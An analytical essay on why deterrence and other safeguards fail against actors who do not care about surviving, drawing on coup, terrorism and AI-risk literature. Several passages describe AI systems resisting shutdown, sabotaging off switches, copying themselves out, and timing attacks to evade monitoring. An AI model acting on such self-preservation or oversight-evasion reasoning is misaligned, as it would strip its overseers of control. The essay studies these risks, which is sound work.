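# Safeguards that fail against actors indifferent to their own survival

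## Power-seeking actors and the safeguards built to contain them

Societies protect themselves against dangerous people partly by making those who cause harm lose more than they gain. Courts threaten prison, rival states keep weapons ready to retaliate, and banks watch for unusual accumulations of money. Some AI researchers have applied the same thinking to AI systems. Most of these safeguards assume an opponent who wants to gain and keep power, and who therefore has something to lose.

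The assumption that an actor wants to survive suits a would-be dictator, who must live through the coup to enjoy its rewards, much better than an attacker who plans to die in the act. Such an attacker cannot be imprisoned or face a rival's revenge in person afterward, and has no use for a bribe payable next year. Which of the usual safeguards still work against an actor who does not care about surviving?

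### Gathering power and holding on to it

A power-seeking actor is a person, group or AI system that gathers resources and influence and tries to keep them, either as ends in themselves or as means to another goal. Such an actor has to think about future payoffs, which are the good or bad things that come to it after a harmful act, such as prison, wealth, reputation or continued operation.

Rulers have strong reasons to think about what will happen to them if they lose power. In *Which Way Out?*, Hein Goemans (2008) traced 2,130 leaders who held executive power between 1919 and 2003 and recorded their fate in the year after they lost office. Of those who left under their country's ordinary rules, 92% retired safely. Of those removed irregularly, such as by a coup, revolt or foreign invasion, 41% went into exile, 22% went to prison and 18% lost their lives. Leaders who take power irregularly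 are also much more likely to lose it that way. *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival* reports that 158 of 308 such leaders (51%) left office irregularly between 1945 and 2015, compared with 14.5% of those who entered by regular means. The two counts cover different years, so combining them is rough, but together they suggest that a leader who seizes power has about a two-in-five chance of ending in exile, prison or death.

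In the standard picture, a power-seeking actor therefore builds up money, followers, weapons or computing power, resists attempts to remove it, and makes its decisive move once it is strong enough to win. Resisting removal can itself be violent. Goemans describes how Idi Amin, as his hold on Uganda was failing in 1978, sent soldiers into Tanzania to pursue mutineers from the Ugandan army, chiefly to deal with the threat from his own military.

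Writers on AI risk use much the same picture. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, focuses on misaligned AI systems, whose goals or behaviour differ from what their developers want, and on their active efforts to gain and maintain power in ways their designers did not intend. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gives an example of a system that waits until it is strong enough to act against people. A very capable system whose only final goal is to calculate digits of pi may cooperate with people for as long as cooperation yields more digits. Once it expects to get more digits by destroying humanity than by helping, its behaviour changes at once, although its goal is the same.

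### Why a harmless goal can give a reason to avoid shutdown

Nobody in Bostrom's example gave the system a desire for power. The argument that it would seek power anyway is called instrumental convergence. Under this argument, agents with very different final goals will tend to seek survival and resources, because these help achieve almost any goal. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2007) gave an early version in *The Basic AI Drives* and called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them.

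Omohundro's own example, in the *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, is a chess-playing robot. His reasoning is roughly that the robot picks whichever actions are most likely to achieve its goal of playing good chess. It can't play chess if its owner switches it off, so any action that lets the owner reach the switch scores very low by the robot's own standard, and an action that blocks the owner scores higher. The robot would resist being switched off even if it had no fear of death or attachment to its own existence, provided its goal was unfinished and it understood enough about the world to see what the switch does.

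The same reasoning gives the robot other subgoals. More computing power would improve its chess, so it has a reason to acquire some. It would play less chess if its owner changed its goal to draughts, so it also has a reason to protect its current goal. Bostrom generalised this into the thesis that some intermediate aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's goals intact, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

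The thesis has conditions. Bostrom argues that an agent has reason to survive if it has a final goal "that extends some way into the future" and can help achieve that goal by staying around. A program that can copy itself may care little about losing one copy, so long as something with the same goal carries on. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, admits an outright exception, a system whose goal is to turn itself off, but sets it aside as irrelevant to most real systems. That is fair for chess robots, but people designing safeguards have to consider the unusual cases too.

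Philosophers have since questioned how strong the tendency is. J. Dmitri Gallow asked what an agent would do if its desires were drawn at random. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), he found some bias towards keeping one's desires and towards choices that leave more choices open later, but no better than even odds that the agent would promote its own survival. This result does not apply to Omohundro's robot, whose goal is not drawn at random but is a continuing job that needs a player. How strong the tendency is in real AI systems therefore depends largely on which goals they end up with, and those goals cannot be determined from the convergence argument alone.

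Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, offers more support for the thesis. Tarsney measures an agent's power by the range of prospects it can bring about, where a prospect is a probability distribution over final outcomes. Under several precise definitions of "a larger range", an agent with randomly drawn preferences is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. Tarsney also constructs an exception. One path lets the agent pick outcome 1 or outcome 2 for certain, and the other leads to a coin toss between outcomes 3 and 4. The first path gives more control, but an agent that prefers both 3 and 4 to 1 and 2 will take the coin toss. An attacker who plans to die makes a similar choice, giving up the many options that staying alive would keep open for the one outcome that matters to them.

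Tarsney expects the thesis to predict most where an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which will tempt almost any agent unless it is already well off or would have to give up a great deal to try. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doubts even that agents will pursue power because it is useful to them. Money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the law. Thorstad argues that supporting the fear of catastrophe requires showing that AI agents would want power so much, and care so little about anything else, that they would accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity to get it. In Thorstad's view, neither the informal arguments nor the formal theorems show that. Chin (2026), in *The Logic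 of Machine Self-Preservation*, reviews trials of current models in which some sabotaged a shutdown script while others almost always let it run.

### The safeguards this picture suggests

If an actor seeks power because it pays, a defender can try to change what pays. In a 2025 essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith breaks the decision into parts, using the example of an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She weighs the money she would get (Carlsmith calls her desire for it "ambition"), her distaste for lying and stealing ("inhibition"), her dread of failing or getting caught ("failure aversion"), and how content she is with simply doing her job ("satisfaction"). She also has to estimate her chance of success. Writing A, I, F and S for these four quantities and p for the chance of success, a simplified version of the comparison says that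 she steals if

p × (A − I) − (1 − p) × F > S.

In Carlsmith's example the odds are even (p = ½), so the condition becomes A − I > F + 2S. The attraction of the money (A), minus her scruples (I), must be greater than her fear of capture (F) plus twice the value of her present life (S). Each family of safeguards acts on a different part of this inequality.

Penalties, such as a prison sentence for embezzlement or a treason trial after a failed coup, raise F. But they can backfire if they apply to actors who give up as well as to those who lose. An arrest warrant that follows a ruler abroad lowers S, the value of stepping down, and so makes fighting on more attractive. *Where Do Ousted Dictators Go?* (Escriba-Folch and Krcmaric, 2017) describes how Muammar Gaddafi, under an arrest warrant from the International Criminal Court in 2011, fought to the death in Libya rather than go into exile.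 One case cannot prove that the warrant caused this, though the paper also finds that exile has become less common among ousted dictators in general.

Rewards raise S. Examples include safe exile for a ruler who leaves quietly and a decent salary for an employee with access to the payment system. Governments often combine threats and inducements, as the Atlantic Council notes in a discussion of deterrence between states.

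Rivals who can retaliate can inflict heavy losses on an actor even when its grab for power succeeds. During the Cold War, each superpower kept enough nuclear weapons to destroy the other after suffering a first strike. Inside a state, the army is often the rival that can retaliate, and Goemans finds that leaders who lose an international crisis or a war face a higher risk of violent removal. For AI, the equivalent is a world with many capable agents. Tarsney suggests that when even the strongest agent cannot hope for anything like absolute power, and trying for it is risky, the convergence thesis is of relatively little use in predicting what an agent will do.

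A developer might use shutdown as a penalty for an AI agent, for example by ending its run if it tries to copy itself to an outside server. This is a serious threat to a robot whose goal is to play chess, because it could no longer play. The threat is much weaker against a system that has nearly finished its task or has copies running elsewhere.

Watching for a build-up does not require the actor to fear anything. Banks report unusual transfers, and data centre operators can look for large computing jobs that nobody can account for. The method relies on the plan needing a long and visible accumulation of resources. Carlsmith notes that an AI agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task may have no time to hack into extra computing power, however useful that would be. Large-scale power-seeking takes time, which gives watchers something to detect, but they have far less to detect when an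 attack needs only one weapon and one afternoon.

Some of these measures can fail even against an entirely self-interested actor. As p approaches 1, the term containing F vanishes, so penalties stop mattering to an actor that is sure of winning. Carlsmith observes that much of the classic writing on AI takeover assumes a system in this position. Penalties may also fail to deter rulers who already expect a coup, whose punishment Goemans describes as "truncated". They may have little more to lose by starting a war and a good deal to gain by winning it.

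### Punishment, denial and incapacitation

Strategists sort these safeguards by how they prevent an act. Deterrence by punishment means threatening to impose a penalty after the act. Deterrence by denial means making the act unlikely to succeed, so that trying is not worthwhile. Incapacitation means removing the actor's ability to act, whatever the actor wants.

Suppose someone is thinking of bombing a government building. A life sentence for bombers is deterrence by punishment, which works only if the would-be bomber expects to live to serve the sentence and minds serving it. Concrete barriers that keep vehicles at a distance offer deterrence by denial, which can work even if the bomber fears nothing that comes later. But the bomber must know about the barriers, believe they will work, and prefer staying at home to a probable failure. For a bomber who has nothing to lose by trying, even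 a small chance of success may be reason enough. Police who seize the explosives incapacitate the bomber, which works regardless of what the bomber believes or wants.

A single measure can do more than one of these jobs. The barriers deter a bomber who hears of them and gives up, and they also protect the building from one who drives at them anyway. Prison deters through the threat of punishment and also incapacitates the people it confines. Snyder (1961), in *Deterrence and Defense*, set out to cover deterring attacks and defending against them in a single theory, since military planners have to balance the two. The balance changes when the opponent has no future payoffs to protect, because a safeguard's deterrent effect may fail while its physical protection still works.

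Threats may still be useful when an attacker is ready to die. Many scholars had written deterrence off on the grounds that terrorists are irrational, value their political ends far above anything a state could threaten, and cannot be found. *Deterring Terrorism* (Trager and Zagorcheva 2005) argues that each claim is either wrong or proves less than people think. Terrorist networks include supporters and allied groups, many of which have things they want to keep. The paper argues that the right threats could stop the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, an armed group in the Philippines, from cooperating with al-Qaida, and might even push it into providing intelligence on al-Qaida's operatives. Whether a threat can prevent an attack therefore depends on how much help the attacker needs and what the helpers stand to lose, as well as on the attacker's own attitude to death.

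## What it means to be indifferent to one's own survival

"Nothing to lose" can describe an attacker who does not mind dying, does not care what happens afterwards, will die for a cause, or will never get another chance. An actor can have any one of these properties without the other three.

### Four properties

Indifference to survival means giving one's own continued existence no value for its own sake. If two futures match in everything else the actor cares about, it has no preference between the one in which it survives and the one in which it doesn't. Few people are like this. With certain exceptions, almost nothing is more valuable to a human being than survival, according to a commentary on Bostrom from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Omohundro's chess robot is indifferent in this sense, because it blocks the off switch only so that it can go on playing. The robot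 has none of the other three properties. It cares about next week's games, expects many more chances to play, and would not accept destruction for anything, because destruction would end the play that is all it values.

Indifference to the aftermath means having no preference between futures that are the same until the act is complete and differ only after that. An actor with this indifference does not care about surviving past the act, but may still want to survive until it is complete. For example, an arsonist might want to live until his fire has burned out and care about nothing after that, even though he could light another fire next week.

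Being willing to die for something means accepting death to achieve or protect a thing that the actor values and that will outlast the actor. An actor that does not care what happens after its death cannot be willing to die for something in this sense. A bomb disposal officer may be willing to die to protect others while loving her life and looking forward to her pension.

An actor has a single chance when it has one opportunity to act and no later dealings with anyone who could respond. An actor that wrongly believes it has a single chance will make the same choices as one that believes it correctly. A tourist who passes a forged banknote an hour before flying home for good has a single chance, but still wants to live and would not die for the money.

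A self-sacrificing actor accepts death or destruction for a cause, person or goal it still values. A nihilistic actor wants destruction and values little or nothing that comes after it. A one-shot actor has, or believes it has, a single chance to act. Many suicide attackers are both self-sacrificing and one-shot.

### Six hard cases

The definitions give clear answers for the robot and the tourist. Other cases strain them.

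| Case | Gives survival no weight | Gives the aftermath no weight | Would die for something | Has a single chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martyr who loves his family | No | No | Yes | Yes, but his family will face any response |
| Killer who wants posthumous fame | Possibly | No | Yes | Yes, if he dies |
| Official on the last day in office | No | No | No | In part |
| Person who wants to die and take others along | Gives it negative weight | Depends on the motive | Depends on the motive | Yes, if the plan works |
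| AI that values only its current task | Yes | Only once the task is done | Only to finish the task | Depends on the task |
| AI content to be switched off | Not necessarily | Not necessarily | Possibly | Not necessarily |

The martyr would rather live, but he accepts death because something else matters more to him. He may still care a great deal about what happens after his death, including how his wife and children fare.

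The killer who wants fame also counts as self-sacrificing, because he gives up his life for a goal he still values, having strangers know his name. The term describes the kind of choice he makes and doesn't imply approval. Newspaper editors can reduce his future fame, even after his death, by leaving his name out.

An official on the last day in office has one final chance to sign a corrupt contract. Voters can no longer punish the official for it, but prosecutors and whoever pays the pension still can. The official therefore meets only the first part of the definition of a single chance, which requires one opportunity and no later dealings. Someone who signs the contract and flies to a country that will not extradite comes much closer to meeting both parts.

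A person who wants to die and kill others goes beyond indifference, because they see survival as a loss. A guard's threat to shoot gives them no reason not to attack, and capture may be what they fear most. They care about what happens after their death if they want the bereaved to suffer for years, but not if they only want everything to stop.

If an AI system's only goal is to complete its current task, whether it is indifferent to its own survival depends on when it commits the harmful act. A chess program whose only goal is to win its current game still has a future payoff to protect if it sabotages its off switch on move 20, because being shut down would stop it from finishing the game. After it has won, it has no payoff left to protect and is indifferent to being shut down.

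An AI that is content to be switched off seems to be the easiest case, but contentment does not follow from giving survival no weight. The philosopher Elliott Thornley modelled an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, lower the chance that someone presses it, or raise that chance. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out the result. In simplified form, let U be the value the agent expects if it keeps running, P the value it expects if it is switched off, and x the chance of a press. Its expected value is

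xP + (1 − x)U = U − x(U − P).

If U is greater than P, the agent does best by making x as small as it can, so it interferes with the button. If P is greater, it does best by making x as large as it can, so it tries to get itself switched off. It has a reason to interfere unless U and P are equal. Both quantities include everything the agent cares about, such as unfinished work, so giving survival no weight does not by itself make them equal. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent cares only about results and not about whether it has tampered with the button. An agent that objected to tampering itself could leave the button alone even if U and P differed.

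### Motives for destroying the world

Some people appear to want destruction on the largest scale. In *Agential Risks*, Torres (2016) imagined a future in which every person on Earth could reach a "doomsday button" and asked who would press it. Anyone who pressed it to cause human extinction would have to be both suicidal, in the sense of placing little value on their own life after the catastrophe, and omnicidal, in the sense of wanting everyone else dead.

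Torres sorted the candidates by motive into five types:

- **Superintelligent AI**, which might be hostile, or might kill people because they stand between it and its goal. Bostrom argues that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so great ability would not guarantee a harmless aim.
- **Idiosyncratic actors**, with a private grievance against other people or society.
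- **Ecoterrorists**, who think the natural world would be better off without humanity or without industry.
- **Religious terrorists**, above all those who expect an apocalypse and want to bring it about.
- **Rogue states**, which might set up a permanent global tyranny but are generally not suicidal.

Most violent groups are not indifferent to their own survival. Torres's *Who would destroy the world?* (2016) gives the example of the Irish Republican Army, which could hardly reclaim Northern Ireland by annihilating humanity. The same article also discusses negative utilitarians, who hold that morality should minimise suffering. R. N. Smart pointed out in 1958 that this view seems to recommend painlessly ending the human race, since people who do not exist cannot suffer. According to Kallenborn and Ackerman's *Existential Terrorism* (2023), no known violent group has adopted negative utilitarianism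 as its platform.

Many of these would-be destroyers are not nihilistic by the definition above. An environmentalist who would die so that forests could recover cares about the world after the act. The Finnish activist Pentti Linkola, whom Kallenborn and Ackerman quote, said he would sacrifice himself without hesitation if it meant millions of people would die. A negative utilitarian also cares about the aftermath, and wants it to be free of pain. These actors would sacrifice themselves for a cause that requires mass death. Nihilistic actors are more likely to be found among the people Torres calls idiosyncratic, though even they may be motivated by revenge or fame.

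Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, later proposed a second typology, based on aim instead of motive. The four aims are killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilisation, provoking global violence or an apocalyptic war, and causing extinction. Torres describes aims as largely independent of motives, and historical cases support this, since radicals who all acted in the name of nature had different aims. The Gaia Liberation Front called for the removal of all humans from the planet. The group RISE wanted to kill nearly everyone and repopulate the Earth with a few enlightened revolutionaries. Ted Kaczynski, who carried out the Unabomber attacks, wanted to bring down industrial society but did not seek extinction.

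People with different motives can also share an aim. James Ellison, who led an American far-right militia, hoped for a race war that would hasten the Second Coming of Christ. Kallenborn and Ackerman suggest that a would-be world dictator might seek a cataclysmic war so that a chosen elite could take control afterwards.

The aim also affects the choice of weapon. Torres reasons that a negative utilitarian would want a method likely to kill everyone, because a partial catastrophe would leave survivors in misery. RISE, by contrast, needed a planet people could still live on.

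Whether the actor expects to survive is also a separate question. The members of RISE expected to survive, and so it seems did members of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed thirteen people by releasing sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Kallenborn and Ackerman describe a leader who wanted to start an apocalyptic war and emerge from it as a new Christ. According to the blog post *Who shapes global risk*, the sociologist Mark Juergensmeyer interviewed members after the attack and concluded that they expected outside forces to start a nuclear war, and hoped to survive it, rebuild the world and hold power in Japan. The accounts disagree about whether the cult meant to cause the apocalypse, but in both, its leaders had plans for the years afterwards.

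Torres found no notable group that combined suicide with omnicide, though some had sought one or the other. That finding is more secure than guesses about what individuals would have done, which nobody can check. For example, Torres judges that James Lee, who took hostages at the Discovery Channel's building near Washington in 2010 and wanted people to stop having children, would probably have pressed a button that sterilised everyone. Declared beliefs are also an uncertain guide. *Who shapes global risk* cites work by Justin Meggitt, who warns that apocalyptic language in groups such as Islamic State often serves to attract recruits or gain bargaining power, and intensifies or fades with the group's fortunes.

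### Why a destroyer might not seek power

If an actor does not expect or want to live in the world it creates, it may seem to have no use for power. The argument can be laid out in four premises:

1. An actor has reason to seek power only if it values power for its own sake or can use it for something else.
2. This actor does not value power for its own sake.
3. This actor has no use for power after the act.
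4. This actor already has all the power the act requires.

If all four are true, the actor has no reason to seek power. The first is close to a definition. The second is true of only some destroyers. A hostage-taker, for example, may enjoy having people at his mercy, though dominating people for a few hours is very different from ruling for a lifetime.

A nihilistic actor has, almost by definition, no use for power after the act, but this is less certain for a self-sacrificing one. Tarsney treats staying alive as a form of power because the dead can do nothing to pursue their goals. That is true of someone working alone, but a martyr may belong to a movement that can pursue his goals after he dies. If the movement will need money and soldiers, he has a reason to help it get them, even though he will never command anyone himself.

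The last premise is the easiest to dispute. A person with a car can kill several people without gathering anything first, but can't kill millions that way. Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that a direct attack on human survival would take extraordinary capability, far beyond that of a typical terrorist organisation. They also think several people acting together have a much better chance than one person alone. Someone who needs recruits for such an attack has to find people who also want to end the world, and there are far fewer of them than people who might join a rebellion for pay, loyalty or adventure.

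An AI system would face similar demands. According to The Sociable, researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, said that to pose a true threat of extinction, an AI would need the goal of causing it, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade people, and the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers. Even after starting a pandemic, it would have to take further steps to reach isolated communities. An AI that wanted extinction and cared about nothing beyond it would therefore have a strong reason to keep itself running until the killing was finished, which might take years.

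*Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) models a biological attack as a chain of steps, all of which the attacker must complete. More powerful actors are rarer but more likely to succeed at each step. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 1,000 weak actors, each with a 10% chance of completing each step, and one strong actor with a 90% chance. If the attack takes five steps, the expected number of successes is 0.01 for the weak actors combined and about 0.59 for the strong one. If it takes only two, the expected numbers are 10 and 0.81. In the model, shortening the chain therefore shifts the likely perpetrator from a powerful actor to one of the many weak ones.

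Sources disagree about how long the chain is now. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that large numbers of people would be motivated to cause a catastrophe and that a lack of technology has been the main thing stopping them. On this view, AI could make the means far easier to get. Kallenborn and Ackerman rated the risk as extremely low in 2023, but they too listed AI among the advances that could lower the barriers considerably.

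### Staying alive and free until the act

A destroyer who needs resources also needs time, and must stay alive and out of prison while gathering them. Suppose an actor cares only about the success of one attack. It can act now with a chance of success p, or prepare for a year and act with a higher chance p′. Let q be the chance that it will still be alive, free and undetected when the year is up. It does better to wait if

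q × p′ > p.

If an attack today has a 10% chance of success, a year's preparation raises that to 40%, and the actor has a 50% chance of lasting the year, then waiting is the better choice because it gives a 20% chance overall. If the police cut the actor's chance of lasting the year to 20%, waiting gives only an 8% chance, and the actor does better to attack at once. Better detection can therefore lead to an earlier but weaker attack.

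Even this temporary interest in survival is not guaranteed. Thorstad points out that survival may serve one of an agent's goals without serving its goals as a whole. A person in despair who wants to die this week and also to kill a great many people cannot do both if the killing would take five years to prepare, and may settle for a smaller attack instead.

A destroyer might avoid the need for resources by exploiting a moment of weakness. Kallenborn and Ackerman describe "existential spoilers", people who sabotage humanity's defence against some other disaster. A sympathiser inside NASA, for example, might wreck a mission to deflect an approaching asteroid. This takes modest skill, but it works only if an asteroid is on its way and nobody can repeat the mission in time. The saboteur doesn't need a large arsenal, but must stay employed, trusted and alive until the right moment, which might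 not come for centuries.

### Where the contrast holds

Power-seekers and destroyers differ most in small attacks, because someone who plans to drive into a crowd and die there doesn't need a fortune or followers. They differ least when preparing very large attacks. A group that hopes to end civilisation may raise money, recruit specialists and hide from the police much as a group planning a coup would. Montague (2023) argues that the research programme behind a highly destructive biological weapon would leave a large and recognisable footprint, and recommends gathering intelligence to find it. Investigators can look for that footprint whether the people behind it intend to rule afterwards or to die.

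A destroyer and a power-seeker still differ in how much power they want and what they will risk to use it. A destroyer can stop gathering power once it has enough for the act, and can give up everything to carry it out, including its own life, whereas a power-seeker has to keep something back to hold on to what it wins. In Carlsmith's inequality, an actor with no fear of failure and no satisfaction in its present life has F = 0 and S = 0, so the condition for acting becomes p × (A − I) > 0. This is true at any chance of success above zero, provided the actor's wish to do the act is stronger than its scruples. Such an actor may wait for better odds, but if waiting will not improve them, it has reason to attack even when it will almost certainly fail.

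## How to tell whether a safeguard depends on future payoffs

Carlsmith's inequality combines the fear of failure and the fear of punishment in one quantity, F, and has no term for the effort of making an attempt. It helps to separate the two fears, because an actor may stop caring about punishment while still caring a great deal about failure. A model from the economics of crime largely separates them.

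### When an attack is worth attempting

Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, applied economists' usual account of choice to crime. A person commits an offence if they expect more from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. Criminals need not have different motives from other people, only different benefits and costs. Let p be the chance of conviction, Y the offender's gain in money or satisfaction, f the punishment in money terms, and U the value the offender places on an outcome. The offence then has an expected value of

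pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y).

If U rises in step with money, this simplifies to Y − pf, the gain minus the average punishment.

Becker's offender always gets Y, and the only doubt is about conviction. Attackers often fail, and some do not mind what happens to them later. A version that allows for both needs six quantities:

- q, the chance that the attack succeeds
- G, the value of success to the actor
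- c, the cost beforehand, including whatever else the actor could have done with the same resources
- r, the chance of punishment afterwards
- L, the size of the loss that punishment would impose
- w, the weight the actor gives its own future, from 1 (full weight) down to 0 (none)

The actor attacks if

qG > c + wrL.

Suppose G = 10, q = 0.5, c = 1, r = 0.8 and L = 20. The attack is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 to the actor. If the actor gives its future full weight (w = 1), it expects to lose 1 + 0.8 × 20 = 17, so it does not attack. If w = 0, the expected punishment of 16 no longer counts and only c = 1 remains, so it attacks. The threshold is w = 0.25, where 1 + 16w = 5, and the actor attacks at any lower weight.

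A government might respond by doubling the penalty to 40. That lowers the switching point to w = 0.125, which deters some people who care a little about their future but not an actor with w = 0. To deter in this example, a penalty must be at least 5/w, which is 20 at w = 0.25, 100 at w = 0.05 and 500 at w = 0.01. Reducing the chance of success works even at w = 0. If guards cut q to 0.08, the attack is worth 0.8, which is less than its cost of 1, so the actor has no reason to try.

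Weinblatt (2008), in *Why the Prevention of Terrorism Requires Extraordinary Solutions*, makes the same point about multiplying by zero and calls a terrorist who gives no weight to punishment "risk-ignorant". Weinblatt adds that deterrence can have a role if the terrorist cares even a little. That is right in principle, but at w = 0.01 the penalty in the example would have to be 25 times as large as the original, and few legal systems can increase a penalty that much.

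The cheapest way to deter ordinary offenders also depends most on w. Becker shows that if offenders care only about the average punishment, society loses least by making conviction very unlikely and the penalty very severe, because policing is expensive. In the example, lowering r to 0.08 and raising L to 200 keeps the expected punishment at 16 with a tenth of the convictions. Neither policy deters an actor with w = 0, and the cheaper one leaves fewer police who might stop the attack. Becker also had American data on serious crimes suggesting that offenders responded more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the penalty, which is evidence against relying on severity alone.

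Nobody can observe a suspect's w directly. Garoupa, Klick and Parisi (2005), in *A Law and Economics Perspective on Terrorism*, note that nobody had empirically assessed terrorists' preferences, and that governments suspected that terrorists minded ordinary punishment as much as other offenders did. It is safer to consider a population of would-be attackers with different values of w. If w were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a quarter would attack at L = 20, an eighth at L = 40 and a sixteenth at L = 80. Cutting q from 0.5 to 0.3 would deter as many people as doubling the original penalty, and cutting it below 0.1 would deter everyone. Harsher penalties could thus prevent most attacks in such a population without deterring the people with the lowest w.

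### Arrest before the act and arrest after it

Police could arrest a bomber the night before an attack or the morning after, and the punishment could be the same. If the bomber doesn't care about his own future, only the earlier arrest deprives him of something he values, because it stops the attack. Fear of arrest before the act therefore works through q, the chance of success, and not through L.

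To see how much early detection is needed, let a be the chance that police catch the actor in advance, and k the chance that the attack succeeds if they don't. Then q = (1 − a)k. With k = 0.5 and the other numbers unchanged, the attack is worth 5 × (1 − a), which falls below the cost of 1 when a exceeds 0.8. Weinblatt recommends spending on early detection rather than heavier sentences for a similar reason.

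People who want to die complicate this test, because they may gain something even from an attack that fails. If dying for the cause is worth 2 to a would-be martyr whether or not the attack succeeds, then at q = 0.08 he expects 0.8 + 2 = 2.8, which exceeds the cost of 1, and he goes ahead. Garoupa and colleagues doubt that this describes many terrorists. Anyone who wanted only martyrdom could charge at a well-protected target with a weapon, without planning. Since terrorists do plan, success presumably matters more to them. This argument is good for organised groups but weaker for a lone person in despair, who may plan very little.

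The same would-be martyr could see execution as a reward, which would make L negative. Garoupa and colleagues suggest that shaming him in front of his associates might deter him better. Weinblatt cites the criminologist John Braithwaite, who argues that heavier sanctions increase both deterrence and defiance, and that defiance is stronger when people care deeply about the freedom under threat. If defiance makes the attack itself more attractive (a larger G), then at w = 0 the heavier threat has only that effect.

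Deterrence also depends on the size of c. A nihilistic actor with no other use for its savings or the coming months may have a cost close to zero, so guards can stop its attack but not deter it. A martyr who loves his life loses it by attacking, whether or not anyone punishes him, so its value belongs in c. If that raises c from 1 to 4, he needs a chance of success above 0.4. Guards who cut q to 0.3 would deter him, but not an actor whose cost is still 1. The protection needed therefore depends on whether an attacker who is willing to die still values his life.

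Dutter and Seliktar (2007), in *Martyr or Not to Martyr*, also adapted the rational-choice theory of crime to suicide attacks. They concluded that passive defences and keeping attackers away from their targets seem most effective, though they conceded that no single policy is best. Their analysis is theoretical and starts from similar assumptions, so it is not an independent test of the model.

Protecting one target may also send an attacker to another. Garoupa and colleagues suggest that terrorists may prefer trains and buses because officials and public buildings are so well protected. Suppose guards cut q to 0.08 at a target worth 10 to the attacker, but q is still 0.5 at an unguarded bus station worth 4. The expected payoff is 0.8 at the guarded target and 2 at the bus station, where an attack has a cost of 1, so the attacker goes to the bus station. The harm may be smaller, but the guards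 have not prevented an attack.

### What a martyr can still lose

Someone who gives no weight to his own future may still care about his children, his movement or his good name. Let v be the weight he gives such things, s the chance that attacking will cause him to lose them, and M the size of the loss. The condition for attacking becomes

qG > c + wrL + vsM.

For a martyr with w = 0, v = 0.5, s = 0.6 and M = 20, and with q, G and c at their starting values, the new term is 0.5 × 0.6 × 20 = 6. His costs are therefore 7 against an expected gain of 5, and he does not attack. He would attack if v were below ⅓. If v and w are both 0, an actor has nothing that anyone could threaten.

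The threat works only if the loss depends on what he does. If soldiers are going to destroy his village anyway, attacking costs him nothing extra and s is zero. Recruiters can also make M negative by ensuring that his family gains from his death. Garoupa and colleagues describe terrorist groups that recruit from close communities, where status can outlast death and members expect their survivors to be rewarded or punished. A government may then achieve more by stopping the rewards than by adding a threat. Weinblatt notes that Israel has tried both in law, banning payments to a suicide bomber's family and allowing the state to demolish its property.

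Threats to relatives or to an organisation can work even if the attacker himself is unmoved. A group that pays a fine for a bombing cannot recover the money from a dead bomber, so Garoupa and colleagues argue that it has to watch its members beforehand. If that leads someone to report him, the threat to the group has lowered his q. One drawback they see is that active terrorists will shift towards activities their families and fellow members can't easily observe. The policy also punishes people for what somebody else did. One option they describe is to exempt families and groups that report a suspect, even when the report fails to prevent the crime.

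### Good behaviour that depends on meeting again

Many people behave well without any threat of prison because they expect to deal with the same people tomorrow. Economists and philosophers study this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or to defect. Four payoffs define it:

- T, the temptation, goes to a player who defects while the other cooperates.
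- R, the reward, goes to each player if both cooperate.
- P, the punishment, goes to each player if both defect.
- S, the sucker's payoff, goes to a player who cooperates while the other defects.

The payoffs rank T > R > P > S. In a single game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both get P even though both prefer R.

Repetition can change this. Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects, and after that defects for ever. Let δ be the weight a player gives the next round compared with the present one. A player who always cooperates gets

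R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ).

A player who defects now gets T once and P from then on:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP / (1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good if R / (1 − δ) ≥ T + δP / (1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives R ≥ T − δ(T − P), and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With the common values T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the condition is δ ≥ 2/4 = 0.5. Defecting gains 2 in this round and loses 2 in every later one, and at δ = 0.5 the discounted later losses total exactly 2. At δ = 0.8, cooperating forever is worth 15 and defecting is worth 9. A player with δ = 0 gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting, and nothing the other player does in later rounds changes that.

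A low δ can mean that the player cares little about later rounds or doubts that there will be any. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that the mathematics is much the same either way, and that as δ approaches zero the repeated game turns into a one-shot game. The two causes can also combine. A patient trader who weights the next round at 0.9, but sees only a 50% chance of staying in business, has an overall δ of 0.45 and does better by cheating.

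A known last round is a further problem, because neither player has a reason to cooperate when the other can no longer respond. Cooperating in the round before then gains nothing either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Real players rarely reason that far back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports little difference between how people play long games of fixed length and games of uncertain length, except in the final few rounds. Reputation may therefore restrain the official with a corrupt contract for most of a career, but it is a poor safeguard in the last week of it.

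### When there is nothing left to take

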